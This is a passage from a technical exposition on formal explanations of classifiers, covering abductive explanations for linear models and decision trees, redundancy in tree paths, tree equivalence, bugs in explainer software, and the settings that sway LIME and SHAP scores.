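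The explanation doesn't have to fix a numeric feature at its exact value. If income has a positive weight and the applicant earns 41,300, a higher income can only raise the sum. The condition "income is 41,300" can become "income is at least 41,300", which applies to many more people and still guarantees the same prediction. For a negative weight, the condition becomes "at most".

A feature with a large weight may not be part of the explanation. *Logic-based Explanations for Linear Support Vector Classifiers with Reject Option* (Rocha Filho, Rocha and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two features that range from 0 to 1 and have weights −0.8 and 2. The classifier adds 0.05 to the weighted sum and predicts the positive class if the result is above 0. For the instance (0.0526, 0.3), the result is 0.608. Changing feature 2 can lower it by at most 0.6, which is not enough to change the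 class, while changing feature 1 can lower it by up to 0.758, which is enough. So feature 1 alone is the explanation, although feature 2's weight is 2.5 times as large in magnitude.

This result depends on the ranges. If feature 2 could go down to −0.01 instead of 0, its drop would be 0.62, and the explanation would need both features. If a feature had no bound in the harmful direction, its drop would be infinite, and every sufficient set would have to include it. Therefore, if every feature of a linear classifier can take any real value, each instance has only one abductive explanation, which lists every feature with a nonzero weight.

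The choice of feature ranges therefore partly determines how long the explanations are. A common choice is the smallest and largest value in the data. One record with an extreme income then widens the income range for every applicant, which can lengthen the explanation for someone with an ordinary income even though the weights are the same. A range based on what is physically or legally possible is easier to defend, but it is often even wider.

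Explainers of neural networks often keep the free features close to their values in the instance, which makes the drops smaller and can shorten the explanation. If every free feature of a linear classifier may move by the same small amount in either direction, each feature's drop is that amount times the absolute value of its weight. The features with the largest absolute weights then come first, whatever their values in the instance.

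### Categories with several values

Many machine learning programs accept only numbers, so analysts often replace a categorical feature with binary columns, one per value, and set exactly one of them to 1 for each instance. This is called one-hot encoding, and an explainer has to account for it.

Suppose the housing columns have weights of 3 for owning, −1 for renting and −2 for living with parents, and the applicant owns a house. The worst alternative is living with parents, so the drop is 3 − (−2) = 5. An explainer that treats the columns as three separate features gets drops of 3, 1 and 2, which total 6, because it allows the applicant to rent and live with parents at the same time. It may then fix more features to guard against this impossible case. It may also list "owns", "does not rent" and "does not live with parents" as three conditions, although the first implies the other two.

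Marques-Silva and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the category as one feature with a contribution for each value. The drop is the current contribution minus the lowest one, as with the radio stations. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019), which deals with tree ensembles, keeps the columns but adds a constraint that exactly one of them is 1. Without such constraints, the list of explanations can contain many redundant ones, according to *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024).

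### Listing every explanation

Sorting the features also makes it possible to list all the abductive explanations. The program goes through the features from the largest drop to the smallest and tries both including and omitting each one. When the included drops reach the required total, it reports the set and backtracks. It also backtracks when the total would fall short even if all the remaining features were included.

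Every set the program reports is minimal. The total was too low before the last feature was added, so that feature is necessary. The other features in the set have drops at least as large, so removing any of them would also leave the total too low. The second backtracking rule keeps the program out of branches that contain no explanation, so the wait between explanations is short.

In Example L, the required total is at least 9. The program includes features 1, 3 and 4 and reports them. It then tries leaving out feature 4, but this gives at most 8, because features 2 and 5 add nothing. Leaving out feature 3 gives at most 7, and leaving out feature 1 gives at most 5. All three totals are below 9, so the search ends, and {1, 3, 4} is the only explanation. If the threshold were 3 instead of 5, the required total would be 7, and the program would report {1, 3} and then {1, 4}.

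Marques-Silva and colleagues tested the program on naive Bayes classifiers for 37 public datasets, with 94,174 instances in all. They capped the output at a million explanations per instance. Some instances had only one explanation, and others reached the cap. The mean was about 29,208, more than anyone would read for one decision, and it would have been at least as high without the cap. The program took 0.23 seconds per instance on average and never more than 12 seconds. Computing a single explanation took at most a few tens of microseconds.

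The earlier method of Shih and colleagues, which first converts the classifier into a decision diagram, did much worse. It only accepts binary features, so the researchers had to retrain the classifiers on one-hot columns, which they call "not ideal" because such columns are not independent. The conversion succeeded for 9 of the 37 classifiers. The other 28 ran out of memory or exceeded the two-hour limit. For the 9 that were converted, listing the explanations from the diagram was still 4 to 20 times slower, not counting the conversion time.

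### Classifiers that may decline to decide

A classifier with a reject option refers doubtful cases to a person or another system. A linear classifier can do this with two thresholds. It predicts the positive class if the sum is above the upper threshold and the negative class if the sum is below the lower one, and declines to decide in between. Choosing the thresholds means weighing the harm of errors against the burden of referrals. On heart disease data, Fernandes and Rocha trained a classifier that declined 42% of the test cases. Its accuracy on the rest was 96%, compared with 86% when it had to decide every case.

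If the classifier does decide, the sorting algorithm works as before, with the upper threshold for positive predictions and the lower one for negative predictions. Explaining why it declined is harder, because the fixed features must now keep the sum from leaving the band at either end:

> drops of the free features ≤ sum − lower threshold, and
> rises of the free features ≤ upper threshold − sum.

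Suppose the classifier in Example L abstained whenever the sum was between 5 and 7. The instance's sum is 6, so the free features may lower or raise it by at most 1. Features 1, 3 and 4 must stay fixed because each can lower the sum by more than 1. Features 2 and 5 can each raise the sum by 1, so freeing both could raise it to 8, and one of them must also be fixed. The explanations are therefore {1, 2, 3, 4} and {1, 3, 4, 5}. Features that were irrelevant to the prediction of class 1 are relevant to the abstention.

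Sorting no longer works in general because a feature may have a large drop and no rise, or the reverse, so there is no single order of importance. Rocha Filho and colleagues therefore free one feature at a time and check each set by linear programming, which finds the highest or lowest value of a sum under linear constraints. Their explanations are minimal but not always the smallest possible. Fernandes and Rocha instead give each feature a variable that is 1 if the feature is fixed and 0 if not, and use a solver to minimise the number of 1s subject to the two conditions. This problem is NP-hard, but the solver took 1.5 to 5.5 milliseconds on average for nine datasets with up to 60 features. For images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels, it took 167 milliseconds, while the method that frees one feature at a time took 65 seconds.

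The table gives the average number of features in the explanations for five of the ten datasets.

| Dataset | Features | Decided, smallest | Decided, one at a time | Declined, smallest | Declined, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Forest cover | 54 | 20.1 | 22.6 | 43.6 | 44.5 |
| Spam | 57 | 28.2 | 30.2 | 44.0 | 48.9 |
| Sonar | 60 | 42.3 | 52.4 | 39.3 | 48.8 |
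| Digits 3 and 8 | 784 | 253 | 361 | 533 | 573 |

Explanations of a refusal were longer on most datasets, as expected, since they must meet two conditions. For diabetes, they contained every feature because the band was only 0.08 wide, so almost any change in the feature values could push the sum out of it.

Some of the other figures look doubtful. For declined heart disease cases, the supposedly smallest explanations averaged 6.84 features and those of the older method 6.61, which is impossible if both methods explained the same cases correctly. For breast cancer data with 30 features, both methods averaged two features or fewer, whereas Rocha Filho and colleagues reported averages of 22 to 27 for another type of linear classifier trained on the same data. Different weights can change the length of explanations, but this gap is very large.

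### Where the sorting argument stops

The exchange argument also works when the contributions add up but aren't weights times values. An additive model, for example, replaces each weight with a curve, so the effect of age can rise and then fall. Each feature still has its own drop, and fixing the features with the largest drops first still gives a smallest explanation. The difficulty is now finding the lowest point of each curve.

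*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that if each feature has a small fixed number of possible values, a smallest explanation for an additive model can be computed in polynomial time for any type of curve. The algorithm can simply try all of a feature's values. The same holds for smooth curves made of simple polynomials, even over continuous ranges. But if the curves are neural networks or boosted trees over continuous ranges, even checking whether a given set of features is sufficient is hard.

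The computation is still manageable for small networks. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) used verification software to narrow down the lowest point of each curve until the order of the drops was clear, letting free features vary only within a set distance of the instance. On credit-risk data, their explanations averaged 5.6 features, compared with 15.6 when a program freed features in the order the dataset listed them. Their method was slower on that data, taking 318 seconds compared with 146, but faster on breast cancer data, taking 36 seconds compared with 635.

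The argument fails when features interact because a feature then has no drop of its own. As in a decision tree, the effect of freeing it depends on which other features are free. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, proved that if a model also contains terms that depend on several features jointly, finding a smallest explanation can be as hard as for an unrestricted neural network, even if each term is limited to a fixed number of features.

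## Computing an abductive explanation for a decision tree

A set of features guarantees a decision tree's prediction exactly when no input that shares the instance's values on those features can reach a leaf of another class. A program can check this leaf by leaf, because every input ends at one of a limited number of leaves. Sorting the features doesn't work here, because the features in a tree interact.

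Most people explain a tree's prediction by reading off the path from the root to the leaf. Any input that meets all the conditions on the path ends at the same leaf, so the features on the path always form a sufficient set, though not necessarily a minimal one.

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, show this with Example T and the instance (1, 0, 1, 1). Since x₁ is 1, the tree tests x₂. Since x₂ is 0, it goes on to x₃ and x₄, which are both 1, so the path contains all four features. But x₃ = 1 and x₄ = 1 guarantee class 1 whatever the first two features are, so {3, 4} is sufficient. It is also minimal, because changing either feature flips the class. The condition x₂ = 0 is particularly misleading because it looks like a reason for class 1, although x₂ = 1 would have led to class 1 two tests sooner.

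Izza and colleagues produced this tree by giving all 16 possible inputs to a tree-learning program called ITI, and other public programs gave paths of the same length. No test can be removed without causing errors, so the tree isn't badly built. A tree has to test the features in some order, so the path also includes tests that turned out not to matter.

With n pairs of features instead of two, the path can contain 2n features while the explanation still has two. But a tree that tests the pairs in order has 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 leaves, so a path of 20 features requires 2,047 leaves. The gap between path and explanation can be even larger in a smaller tree. For example, a tree that predicts class 1 if any of 20 features is 1, and tests them one after another until it reaches a 1, has only 21 leaves. If only the last feature is 1, the path contains all 20 features, but the last one alone is sufficient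 for the prediction.

### Freeing the path features one at a time

The general procedure that frees one feature at a time works well for trees because each check is easy. A feature blocks a path if its value in the instance contradicts the path's condition on it. If a fixed feature blocks a path, no input that shares the fixed values can follow that path to its leaf. The algorithm has three steps.

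1. List the paths that end in another class, and note which features block each one.
2. Fix the features on the instance's own path and free all the others.
3. Go through the fixed features one at a time. If every listed path still has a blocking feature among the other fixed ones, free the feature for good. Otherwise, keep it.

Example T has four paths to class 0. For the instance (1, 0, 1, 1), the list looks like this:

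| Path to class 0 | Blocking features |
|---|---|
| x₁ = 0, x₃ = 0 | 1 and 3 |
| x₁ = 0, x₃ = 1, x₄ = 0 | 1 and 4 |
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 0 | 3 |
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 1, x₄ = 0 | 4 |

Feature 1 can be freed, because features 3 and 4 still block all four paths. Feature 2 blocks no paths, so it can be freed too. Freeing feature 3 would open the third path, and freeing feature 4 would open the fourth, so both must stay, and the abductive explanation is {3, 4}.

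For a tree with 1,000 leaves and at most ten features on a path, the algorithm needs fewer than 10,000 path checks. A program can do less work by counting how many fixed features still block each path. It keeps a feature fixed if freeing it would reduce any count to zero. Otherwise, it frees the feature and lowers the count of each path that the feature blocked. With this method, the program uses each entry in the list at most twice.

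Izza and colleagues also give a fast algorithm for checking whether a path contains any unneeded feature. At each node on the path, the algorithm frees the feature tested there and searches the branch that the instance did not take for a reachable leaf of another class. These side branches don't overlap, so the algorithm visits each node at most once. If the path tests a feature several times, the feature is unneeded only if none of the searches at those nodes finds such a leaf.

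A path may test the same numeric feature more than once. If it requires an income above 20,000 and later an income of at most 50,000, the program should combine the two conditions into one range. Income then blocks the path if the applicant's income lies outside that range. For the applicant's own path, the explanation can also state such a range instead of the exact income.

Some trees contain impossible paths, such as one that requires a feature's value to be above 5 and later below 3. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) points to two published trees with this fault. An explainer that treats the leaf of such a path as reachable may keep a feature only to block a path that no input can follow. The explanation would still be sufficient but might not be minimal. Removing the impossible paths beforehand solves the problem and takes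 little time.

### All the explanations of one prediction

The list of blocking features also gives the contrastive explanations. If the features that block a path change to values that meet its conditions, the input reaches that path's leaf and gets another class. Each entry is therefore a set of features that can change the prediction, though it may not be minimal. For (1, 0, 1, 1), the entry {1, 3} is not minimal because changing feature 3 alone can change the prediction. The contrastive explanations are {3} and {4}.

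The list contains every contrastive explanation. Suppose that changing some set of features Y alters the class. The changed input then follows one of the listed paths, so Y must include every feature that blocked this path. If Y is minimal, it consists of exactly those features. A prediction therefore has at most as many contrastive explanations as the tree has leaves of other classes.

A rejected applicant can find which values to aim for in the path that a contrastive explanation came from, but not in the explanation alone. If income and savings block a path to approval, the path's conditions show how much of each would be enough, provided the applicant's other values stay the same.

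The abductive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations. For a tree, a program can compute all the contrastive explanations and give them to a solver as constraints of the form "fix at least one of these features". The program removes any unneeded features from each set the solver finds, then prevents the solver from returning any set that contains the result. The solver can also look for a set with the fewest features, although this is NP-hard in general.

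Because the algorithm starts from the instance's path, it finds only explanations that lie within that path. For (1, 1, 1, 1), it returns {1, 2} and can never return {3, 4}. In 2022, Izza and colleagues chose to consider only explanations within the path because they thought the others gave little insight into why inputs on that path get their class. One advantage is that the same explanation applies to every input on the path. But {3, 4} also guarantees the prediction, and someone who wants to know whether x₃ is relevant needs the full list of explanations.

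### How common redundant paths are

The 2022 paper has four running examples, two from textbooks and two from research on optimal sparse trees, which are designed to combine high accuracy with few leaves. Each example has a path with at least one unneeded feature.

| Tree | Features on the path | Sufficient features |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a user reads a text (textbook) | Length, thread, author | Length, author |
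| Tree with six categorical features (textbook) | Texture, root, surface, colour | Texture, root, surface |
| Tic-tac-toe positions (sparse tree) | Centre and all four corners | Bottom-right and top-right corners |
| Reoffending (sparse tree) | Prior offences, age, juvenile crimes | Prior offences, age |

In the tic-tac-toe tree, each feature records whether there is an X on one square. The path covers boards with an X in both right corners but none in the centre or the left corners. Izza and colleagues tried all eight combinations of values for the centre and the left corners. The class was the same every time, so the explanation doesn't need those three features.

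They chose these examples to make a point, so the table doesn't show how often redundancy occurs. Their experiments give a better idea. In 2020, they trained trees on public datasets with two well-known learning programs. For many of the datasets, most of the tree's paths were redundant, meaning they contained an unneeded feature, and the share was often above 80%. In some trees, redundant paths covered as much as 98% of all possible inputs. That figure counts every combination of feature values equally, so it doesn't mean that 98% of real applicants would get an overlong explanation. The 2022 study added more learning programs, including several for optimal trees, and many trees from textbooks and research papers. It found redundancy throughout, and removing it always took negligible time.

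Redundancy is so common for a simple reason. In a tree with two classes and binary features, where every test is needed, suppose one branch of a test leads straight to a leaf of class 1 and the other leads to further tests. At least one leaf below those further tests must also have class 1, because if they all had class 0, the further tests would be pointless. On the path to that leaf, the earlier test is redundant, because its other branch leads straight to class 1.

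A tree of this kind can avoid redundant paths only if no test has a leaf on one side and further tests on the other. For example, a tree has no redundant path if it tests x₁ and then predicts the value of x₂ when x₁ is 1 and the value of x₃ when x₁ is 0. Izza and colleagues proved that trees without redundancy can represent only a very restricted class of functions, which they consider unlikely to arise in practice.

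### Whether trees explain themselves

The statistician Leo Breiman wrote that "on interpretability, trees rate an A+", as Izza and colleagues note. Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence* (McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues, 2026), which Rudin co-wrote, still describes single trees as "strong interpretable classifiers".

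Anyone can see all of a small decision tree's logic and trace an input through it without software. The path the input follows is part of the model, so it can't misrepresent the model as an approximation could. Every input that meets the path's conditions also gets the same prediction, a guarantee that LIME and SHAP scores don't provide.

Izza and colleagues object that the path may contain conditions irrelevant to the prediction. In medicine, for instance, an unneeded condition could distract a doctor from the symptoms that matter. Keeping trees shallow makes paths shorter but doesn't remove the problem. In one of their examples, an optimal-tree program produced a tree that decides whether to play tennis by testing humidity and then outlook. On a humid, overcast day the path contains both features, although the overcast sky alone guarantees the prediction. By the argument above, every tree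 with two binary tests and three leaves has a redundant path if both tests are needed.

The two sides mean different things by "interpretable". Izza and colleagues conclude that trees should not count as interpretable, but only "as long as interpretability of decision trees equates with succinctness of explanations". Someone who instead wants to be able to inspect every step of a model can accept all their results and still prefer a tree. Marques-Silva calls proposals to replace complex models with interpretable ones "largely discredited", which goes further than this evidence allows. It shows that a path is often longer than an explanation needs to be, and that a fast algorithm can shorten the explanation without changing the tree.

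In 2025, Rudin's group proposed a method that, among other things, explains a tree's predictions from a simplified formula instead of from the path.

### Different trees for the same classifier

A path also depends on how the tree is arranged. If Example T tested x₃ and x₄ first, it would classify every input as before, but the path for (1, 0, 1, 1) would contain only those two features. The abductive explanation is {3, 4} for both trees, because its definition depends only on the class each input gets. Two trees are equivalent if they give the same class to every possible input, and equivalent trees have the same abductive explanations.

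Learning programs produce many equivalent trees. Researchers sometimes collect the Rashomon set, which is all the trees that perform nearly as well as the best one on a dataset. They use it, for example, to measure how much a feature matters across all good models. A classifier that appears in the set as 50 different trees counts 50 times, which distorts the result.

*Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Rudin and others, 2025) removes such duplicates by converting each tree into a formula and keeping only one tree per formula. The conversion uses the Quine–McCluskey method from the 1950s, which first lists all the minimal rules that guarantee a class and then picks a smallest collection that covers every input in that class. The paper reports that many trees in the Rashomon sets had identical logic.

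Marques-Silva and Ignatiev replied in September 2025 with two objections. One was speed, given how many minimal rules a tree can have. The other was that the method could wrongly report equivalent trees as different, because a function may have several smallest formulas. For example, consider a function that is true when three binary values are not all equal. One smallest formula for it is

> (x and not y) or (y and not z) or (z and not x),

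and another is

> (y and not x) or (z and not y) or (x and not z).

If the program returned the first formula for one tree and the second for an equivalent tree, it would treat them as different classifiers. The 2025 method avoids this by sorting the rules and requiring the selection step to make the same choices every time. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev accept that these two conditions are enough, but argue that the second may fail in practice because most programming languages don't guarantee identical behaviour from one run to the next.

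There is a simpler way to compare two trees, and researchers have known efficient methods since the 1980s. A program can take each pair of leaves with different classes, one from each tree, and check whether any input meets the conditions of both paths. The trees are equivalent exactly when no pair has such an input. The running time grows with the product of the numbers of leaves. On trees chosen to trigger the worst case of the older method, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev's own polynomial-time algorithms were orders of magnitude faster.

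In November 2026, McTavish and colleagues acknowledged that their earlier method was only suitable for shallow trees, but pointed out that comparing every pair of trees is also slow when the collection is large. For instance, a set of 12,785 trees has about 82 million pairs. Their new algorithm keeps a list of test inputs on which each tree kept so far gives a different combination of answers. If a new tree's answers match those of no kept tree, it is a new classifier. If they match those of one kept tree, the algorithm compares the two trees in full. It discards the new tree if the two are equivalent. Otherwise, it finds an input on which they differ and adds that input to the list. Each new tree therefore needs at most one full comparison.

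The new algorithm was several orders of magnitude faster than both earlier approaches on the Rashomon sets tested, whose trees had a depth of at most four. It compares predictions instead of formulas, so the objection about several smallest formulas no longer applies. It also finds duplicates that the 2025 method missed, because it takes into account that someone under 30 is also under 40. For COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending, the Rashomon sets contained 12,785 trees on average. The 2025 method reduced them to 2,135 and the new one to 641, so about 95% of the trees were duplicates.

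### Errors in the explainer

The algorithms in this section come with proofs, but a program that implements them may still contain mistakes. The software library PyXAI explains decision trees, random forests and boosted trees. In *PyXAI*, Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues present its explanations as faithful because the library derives them from the model itself. In a 2025 validation study, Huang, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva checked its abductive and contrastive explanations for forests and boosted trees and found some that were wrong or unnecessarily long.

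In their response, *About the paper "Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers"*, PyXAI's developers confirmed one bug, which affected random forests with two classes. When equal numbers of trees voted for each class, PyXAI applied the tie-break rule incorrectly, so some of its explanations were wrong. The developers said such cases did not look very frequent in the study's results, and they fixed the bug.

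They attributed most of the other discrepancies, which they called numerous, to a difference in definitions. PyXAI looks for minimal sets of conditions from the trees, not minimal sets of features. In their example, a model approves a drug for patients who are older than 5 and either at most 30 or unvaccinated. For an unvaccinated 25-year-old, the only abductive explanation in terms of features is age, since being 25 guarantees approval. PyXAI also gives "older than 5 and unvaccinated". They counted this as an error because vaccination is unneeded once the age is fixed at 25. But neither condition is enough alone, and the pair also covers unvaccinated patients over 30, whom the age-only explanation doesn't cover.

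This defence is reasonable for explanations that include unneeded features, but not for sets that fail to guarantee the prediction. The developers also said that some of the wrong contrastive explanations appeared only because PyXAI's rules about how conditions are related, such as the rule that anyone over 30 is also over 5, were not turned on in the study. Users who leave these rules off can get the same wrong results.

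PyXAI's *Release Notes* describe another source of error. XGBoost, a popular program for training boosted trees, changed how it stores the starting score to which the trees add their own scores. PyXAI misread this score in newer XGBoost versions and produced wrong predictions and explanations until its developers fixed the problem in version 2.0.0. In such a case, the explainer may compute a correct explanation, but for a slightly different model. A user can check for this kind of error by comparing the predictions of the original model and the explainer's copy on the same inputs.

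For a single tree, anyone can check an explanation without trusting the program that produced it:

- To check sufficiency, go through every leaf of another class and find a feature in the explanation that blocks its path. For {3, 4} in Example T, feature 3 blocks the first and third paths in the list, and feature 4 blocks the second and fourth.
- To check minimality, find a counterexample for each feature in the explanation. This is an input that keeps the instance's values on the other features in the explanation but gets another class. For {3, 4}, the inputs (1, 0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 1, 0) are both in class 0.

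An explainer could print this evidence with each explanation. For a forest, users can still check a counterexample by running the model, but proving sufficiency requires a solver.

Another option is to prove that the explainer is correct. Marques-Silva stresses that formal guarantees only matter if users can check the software for bugs, and cites his 2023 work with Aurélie Hurault on a certified explainer for monotonic classifiers. A certified program comes with a computer-checked proof that it meets its specification. Such a proof would rule out mistakes like the wrong tie-break rule if the specification covered ties. Someone would still have to choose which definition of an explanation to use and check that the program received the right starting score.

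## Running LIME and SHAP and reading their scores

LIME and SHAP can both treat the classifier as a black box, running it on altered versions of the instance and turning the outputs into scores. SHAP also has exact versions for linear models and trees.

### How LIME fits its linear model

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure, which has four steps.

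1. Create altered copies of the instance, typically 5,000, by changing some of its values at random.
2. Run the classifier on each copy and record the output, usually the probability of a class.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the instance.
4. Fit a linear model with at most K features to the weighted outputs. Its coefficients are the scores.

The user chooses K, the number of features in the explanation. LIME selects these features with the lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. It then refits the coefficients of the selected features.

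In LIME's usual version for tabular data, the linear model has one variable per feature, which is 1 if the copy keeps the instance's value and 0 if it doesn't. If LIME explains the weighted sum in Example L, the coefficients are (5, −1, 3, 2, −1). For instance, keeping feature 1 at 1 adds 5 compared with changing it, and keeping feature 3 at 0 avoids a loss of 3. The sum is already linear in these variables, so the fit is perfect for any weighting of the copies if K is at least five.

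A linear model can't fit the class of 0 or 1 perfectly, so here the weights affect the coefficients. The figures below assume that both values of every feature are equally common, the sample is very large and the regression has no penalty on large coefficients. If all copies have the same weight, the coefficients for Example L are (0.5, −0.125, 0.375, 0.125, −0.125). If almost all the weight is on the copies closest to the instance, they approach (1, 0, 1, 1, 0), where the three features with a coefficient of 1 are those that can each flip the class alone. In Example T, no single change can flip the class of (1, 1, 1, 1), so all four coefficients are 0.375 under equal weights and approach 0 as the weight shifts to the closest copies.

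### The settings behind a LIME score

**Kernel width** controls how quickly the weights fall with distance. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analysed the default version for tables, where distance depends on how many features differ. By their formula, a copy that differs from the instance on every feature still has about half the weight of one that differs on none. So LIME's default scores are less local than the "local" in its name suggests. In an experiment on wine data, changing the kernel width changed the sign of a coefficient.

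The problem gets worse with many features, because most copies are then about equally far from the instance. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) applied LIME to a credit model with 100 features, and LIME gave almost all of them similar importance.

**Discretisation.** By default, LIME divides each numeric feature into four bins with equal shares of the data, and a copy "keeps" the instance's value if it falls into the same bin. Garreau and von Luxburg show that, for a linear model, the coefficient is the feature's weight times the difference between the average value in the instance's bin and the mean of the other bins' averages. Suppose the data are spread evenly between −10 and 10 and the instance has the value 1. With four bins, the instance's bin averages 2.5 and the others average −0.83, so the coefficient is 3.33 times the weight. With five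 bins, the instance is in the middle bin and both averages are 0, so the coefficient is 0. In their experiment with ten features, changing from four bins to five brought every coefficient close to zero, although the model and the instance were the same.

LIME gives two instances in the same bins the same explanation, apart from random noise, even if the classifier gives them different outputs. For a tree, LIME can also give a feature a large coefficient even if the tree's output is constant around the instance. This can happen if the output is high in a distant region where that feature falls into the same bin.

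**Sample size and random seed.** Every run of LIME draws new copies, so the scores vary. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, explained one prediction of a random forest for breast cancer 100 times, with 1,000 copies per run and five features per explanation. Only three features appeared in all 100 explanations. In a separate set of 20 runs, 61% of pairs of runs had the same top feature. For a neural network with 600 inputs that predicts sepsis, the figure was 37% for one patient and 31% for another. *SAM* (2020) reports that LIME's explanations of images are also sensitive to the seed and the sample size.

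Zhou and colleagues address this by testing, each time the lasso is about to add a feature, whether the leading candidate would probably still lead in a new sample. If not, the program draws more copies and starts again. With up to 10,000 copies, all 20 runs on the breast cancer case agreed on the first four features. No sample size can settle the order of two features that matter equally, so the program needs an upper limit on the number of copies. Visani and colleagues leave LIME unchanged and measure its stability. They repeat the run and calculate how many selected features two runs share on average, and how often their coefficients agree within statistical error.

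More copies reduce random variation but don't correct a poor choice of bins or kernel width. A user who runs LIME once won't see either problem. Bove, Laugel and colleagues note in *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) that such settings can strongly affect explanations and that users may not know the settings exist.

### How SHAP divides up a prediction

In the game behind SHAP, the value of a set S of features is the classifier's expected output when the features in S have their values from the instance and the others vary:

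> v(S) = average of f(x) over inputs with xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S.

Here f is the output to be explained, such as a weighted sum, a probability or a class of 0 or 1. The SHAP score of feature i is its Shapley value in this game:

> φᵢ = sum over all sets S without i of |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! × (v(S with i) − v(S)).

*An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) gives an equivalent definition that explains the fraction. If the features are fixed one after another, feature i's score is the change in expected output when i is fixed, averaged over all possible orders.

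In Example T, the tree classifies 7 of the 16 possible inputs as class 1, so if they are equally likely, the expected output with nothing fixed is 7/16. Fixing x₁ at 1 raises it to 5/8, a gain of 3/16. If x₂ is already fixed at 1, fixing x₁ raises the expected output from 5/8 to 1, a gain of 3/8. If x₃ and x₄ are already fixed, the class is certain and fixing x₁ gains nothing. The score of x₁ is its average gain over all 24 orders in which the features can be fixed, which is 9/64, or about 0.14. The other three features have the same score by symmetry. The four scores sum to 9/16, the difference between the tree's output of 1 and the expected output of 7/16.

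### The background distribution

To calculate an expected output, SHAP needs a distribution from which to draw the values of the free features. This background distribution can be uniform over all possible inputs, a sample of the training data, or a single reference input. The choice strongly affects the scores. The table shows SHAP scores for the weighted sum in Example L.

| Background | Average output | Scores for features 1 to 5 |
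|---|---|---|
| Independent features, both values equally common | 2 | 2.5, −0.5, 1.5, 1, −0.5 |
| The same, but feature 1 is 1 in 90% of inputs | 4 | 0.5, −0.5, 1.5, 1, −0.5 |
| Only the input (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 5, 0, 0, 2, −1 |
| Features 4 and 5 always equal, with conditioning | 2 | 2.5, −0.5, 1.5, 0.25, 0.25 |

Feature 1 has the largest score in the first row. In the second row, it scores lower than features 3 and 4 because x₁ = 1 is now so common that it barely distinguishes the instance from the average. With the all-zeros background, feature 3 scores zero because its value matches the background, although every sufficient set must contain it. The abductive explanation is {1, 3, 4} in every row because it depends only on which inputs are possible.

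The last row involves a further choice between conditioning and intervention, which matters when features depend on each other. Conditioning draws the free features only from inputs that match the fixed values. If features 4 and 5 are always equal, fixing one also determines the other, so they share the credit for their joint effect. Feature 5 therefore gets a positive score even though its weight is negative. Intervention draws the free features from the whole background. It gives the scores in the first row, but it runs the classifier on inputs where features 4 and 5 differ, which never occur in the data.

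*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defines SHAP scores by conditioning. To simplify the calculation, it assumes that features are independent, in which case conditioning and intervention give the same result. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) notes that common software intervenes by default, and cites research that describes the choice as "true to the model or true to the data". Intervention suits someone who wants to know how the classifier uses its inputs, because conditioning can give a nonzero score to a feature the classifier ignores if that feature is correlated with one it uses.

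Preparing the data differently can also change the scores. Patel trained a random forest on census data, then replaced each age with the midpoint of one of three ranges before passing it to the forest. This changed the predicted class for 5.8% of 120 people. For 94% of them, the class stayed the same but the SHAP score for age moved more than it normally does between two runs with different seeds. The top three features typically stayed the same, so a reader who looked only at those would not notice the change.

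### Exact scores for linear models and trees

People often describe SHAP as a sampling method, but for linear models it needs no sampling. With independent features, or with intervention, Lundberg and Lee give the score as

> φᵢ = wᵢ × (vᵢ − the average of feature i in the background).

With both values equally common in Example L, the average of every feature is 0.5. The score of feature 1 is 5 × (1 − 0.5) = 2.5, and that of feature 3 is −3 × (0 − 0.5) = 1.5. The five scores add up to 4, the difference between the instance's sum of 6 and the average of 2. (The paper gives the model's constant term as the starting point instead of the average output, which is only correct if every feature averages zero.)

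For this background, the positive scores of 2.5, 1.5 and 1 are half the drops of features 1, 3 and 4. Sorting the features by score therefore gives the order in which the exact algorithm for linear classifiers fixes them.

However, the scores don't show where to stop, because they explain the sum and don't depend on the threshold. The table shows what happens if only the threshold changes.

| Threshold | Smallest abductive explanation |
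|---|---|
| −4 or lower | None needed, the class never changes |
| Above −4, up to 1 | {1} |
| Above 1, up to 4 | {1, 3}, or {1, 4} if the threshold is at most 3 |
| Above 4, up to 6 | {1, 3, 4} |

The SHAP scores are the same in all four rows. Someone who also knew the threshold and the background could use these scores to work out the stopping point, but this would amount to running the exact algorithm.

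SHAP can also explain the class directly. The scores for Example L are then about (0.34, −0.06, 0.32, 0.20, −0.06), which add up to 0.75. The order is the same, but feature 1 is now barely ahead of feature 3. A user who compares explanations should therefore check which output each one explains. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025), for example, applies both methods to logistic regression, a linear model that converts its sum into a probability. It uses SHAP to explain the sum and LIME to explain the probability.

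**TreeSHAP.** A tree's expected output is easy to calculate for a given set of fixed features. At a node that tests a fixed feature, the program follows the instance's branch. At any other node, it follows both branches and weights them by their share of the training data. But m features have 2ᵐ subsets, so repeating this for each one is too slow. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced an algorithm that handles all the subsets in one pass by tracking what proportion of the subsets of each size would lead to each leaf. Its running time grows with T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in a tree and D the greatest depth. For 100 trees with 64 leaves each and a depth of six, this product is 230,400, while 30 features have over a billion subsets.

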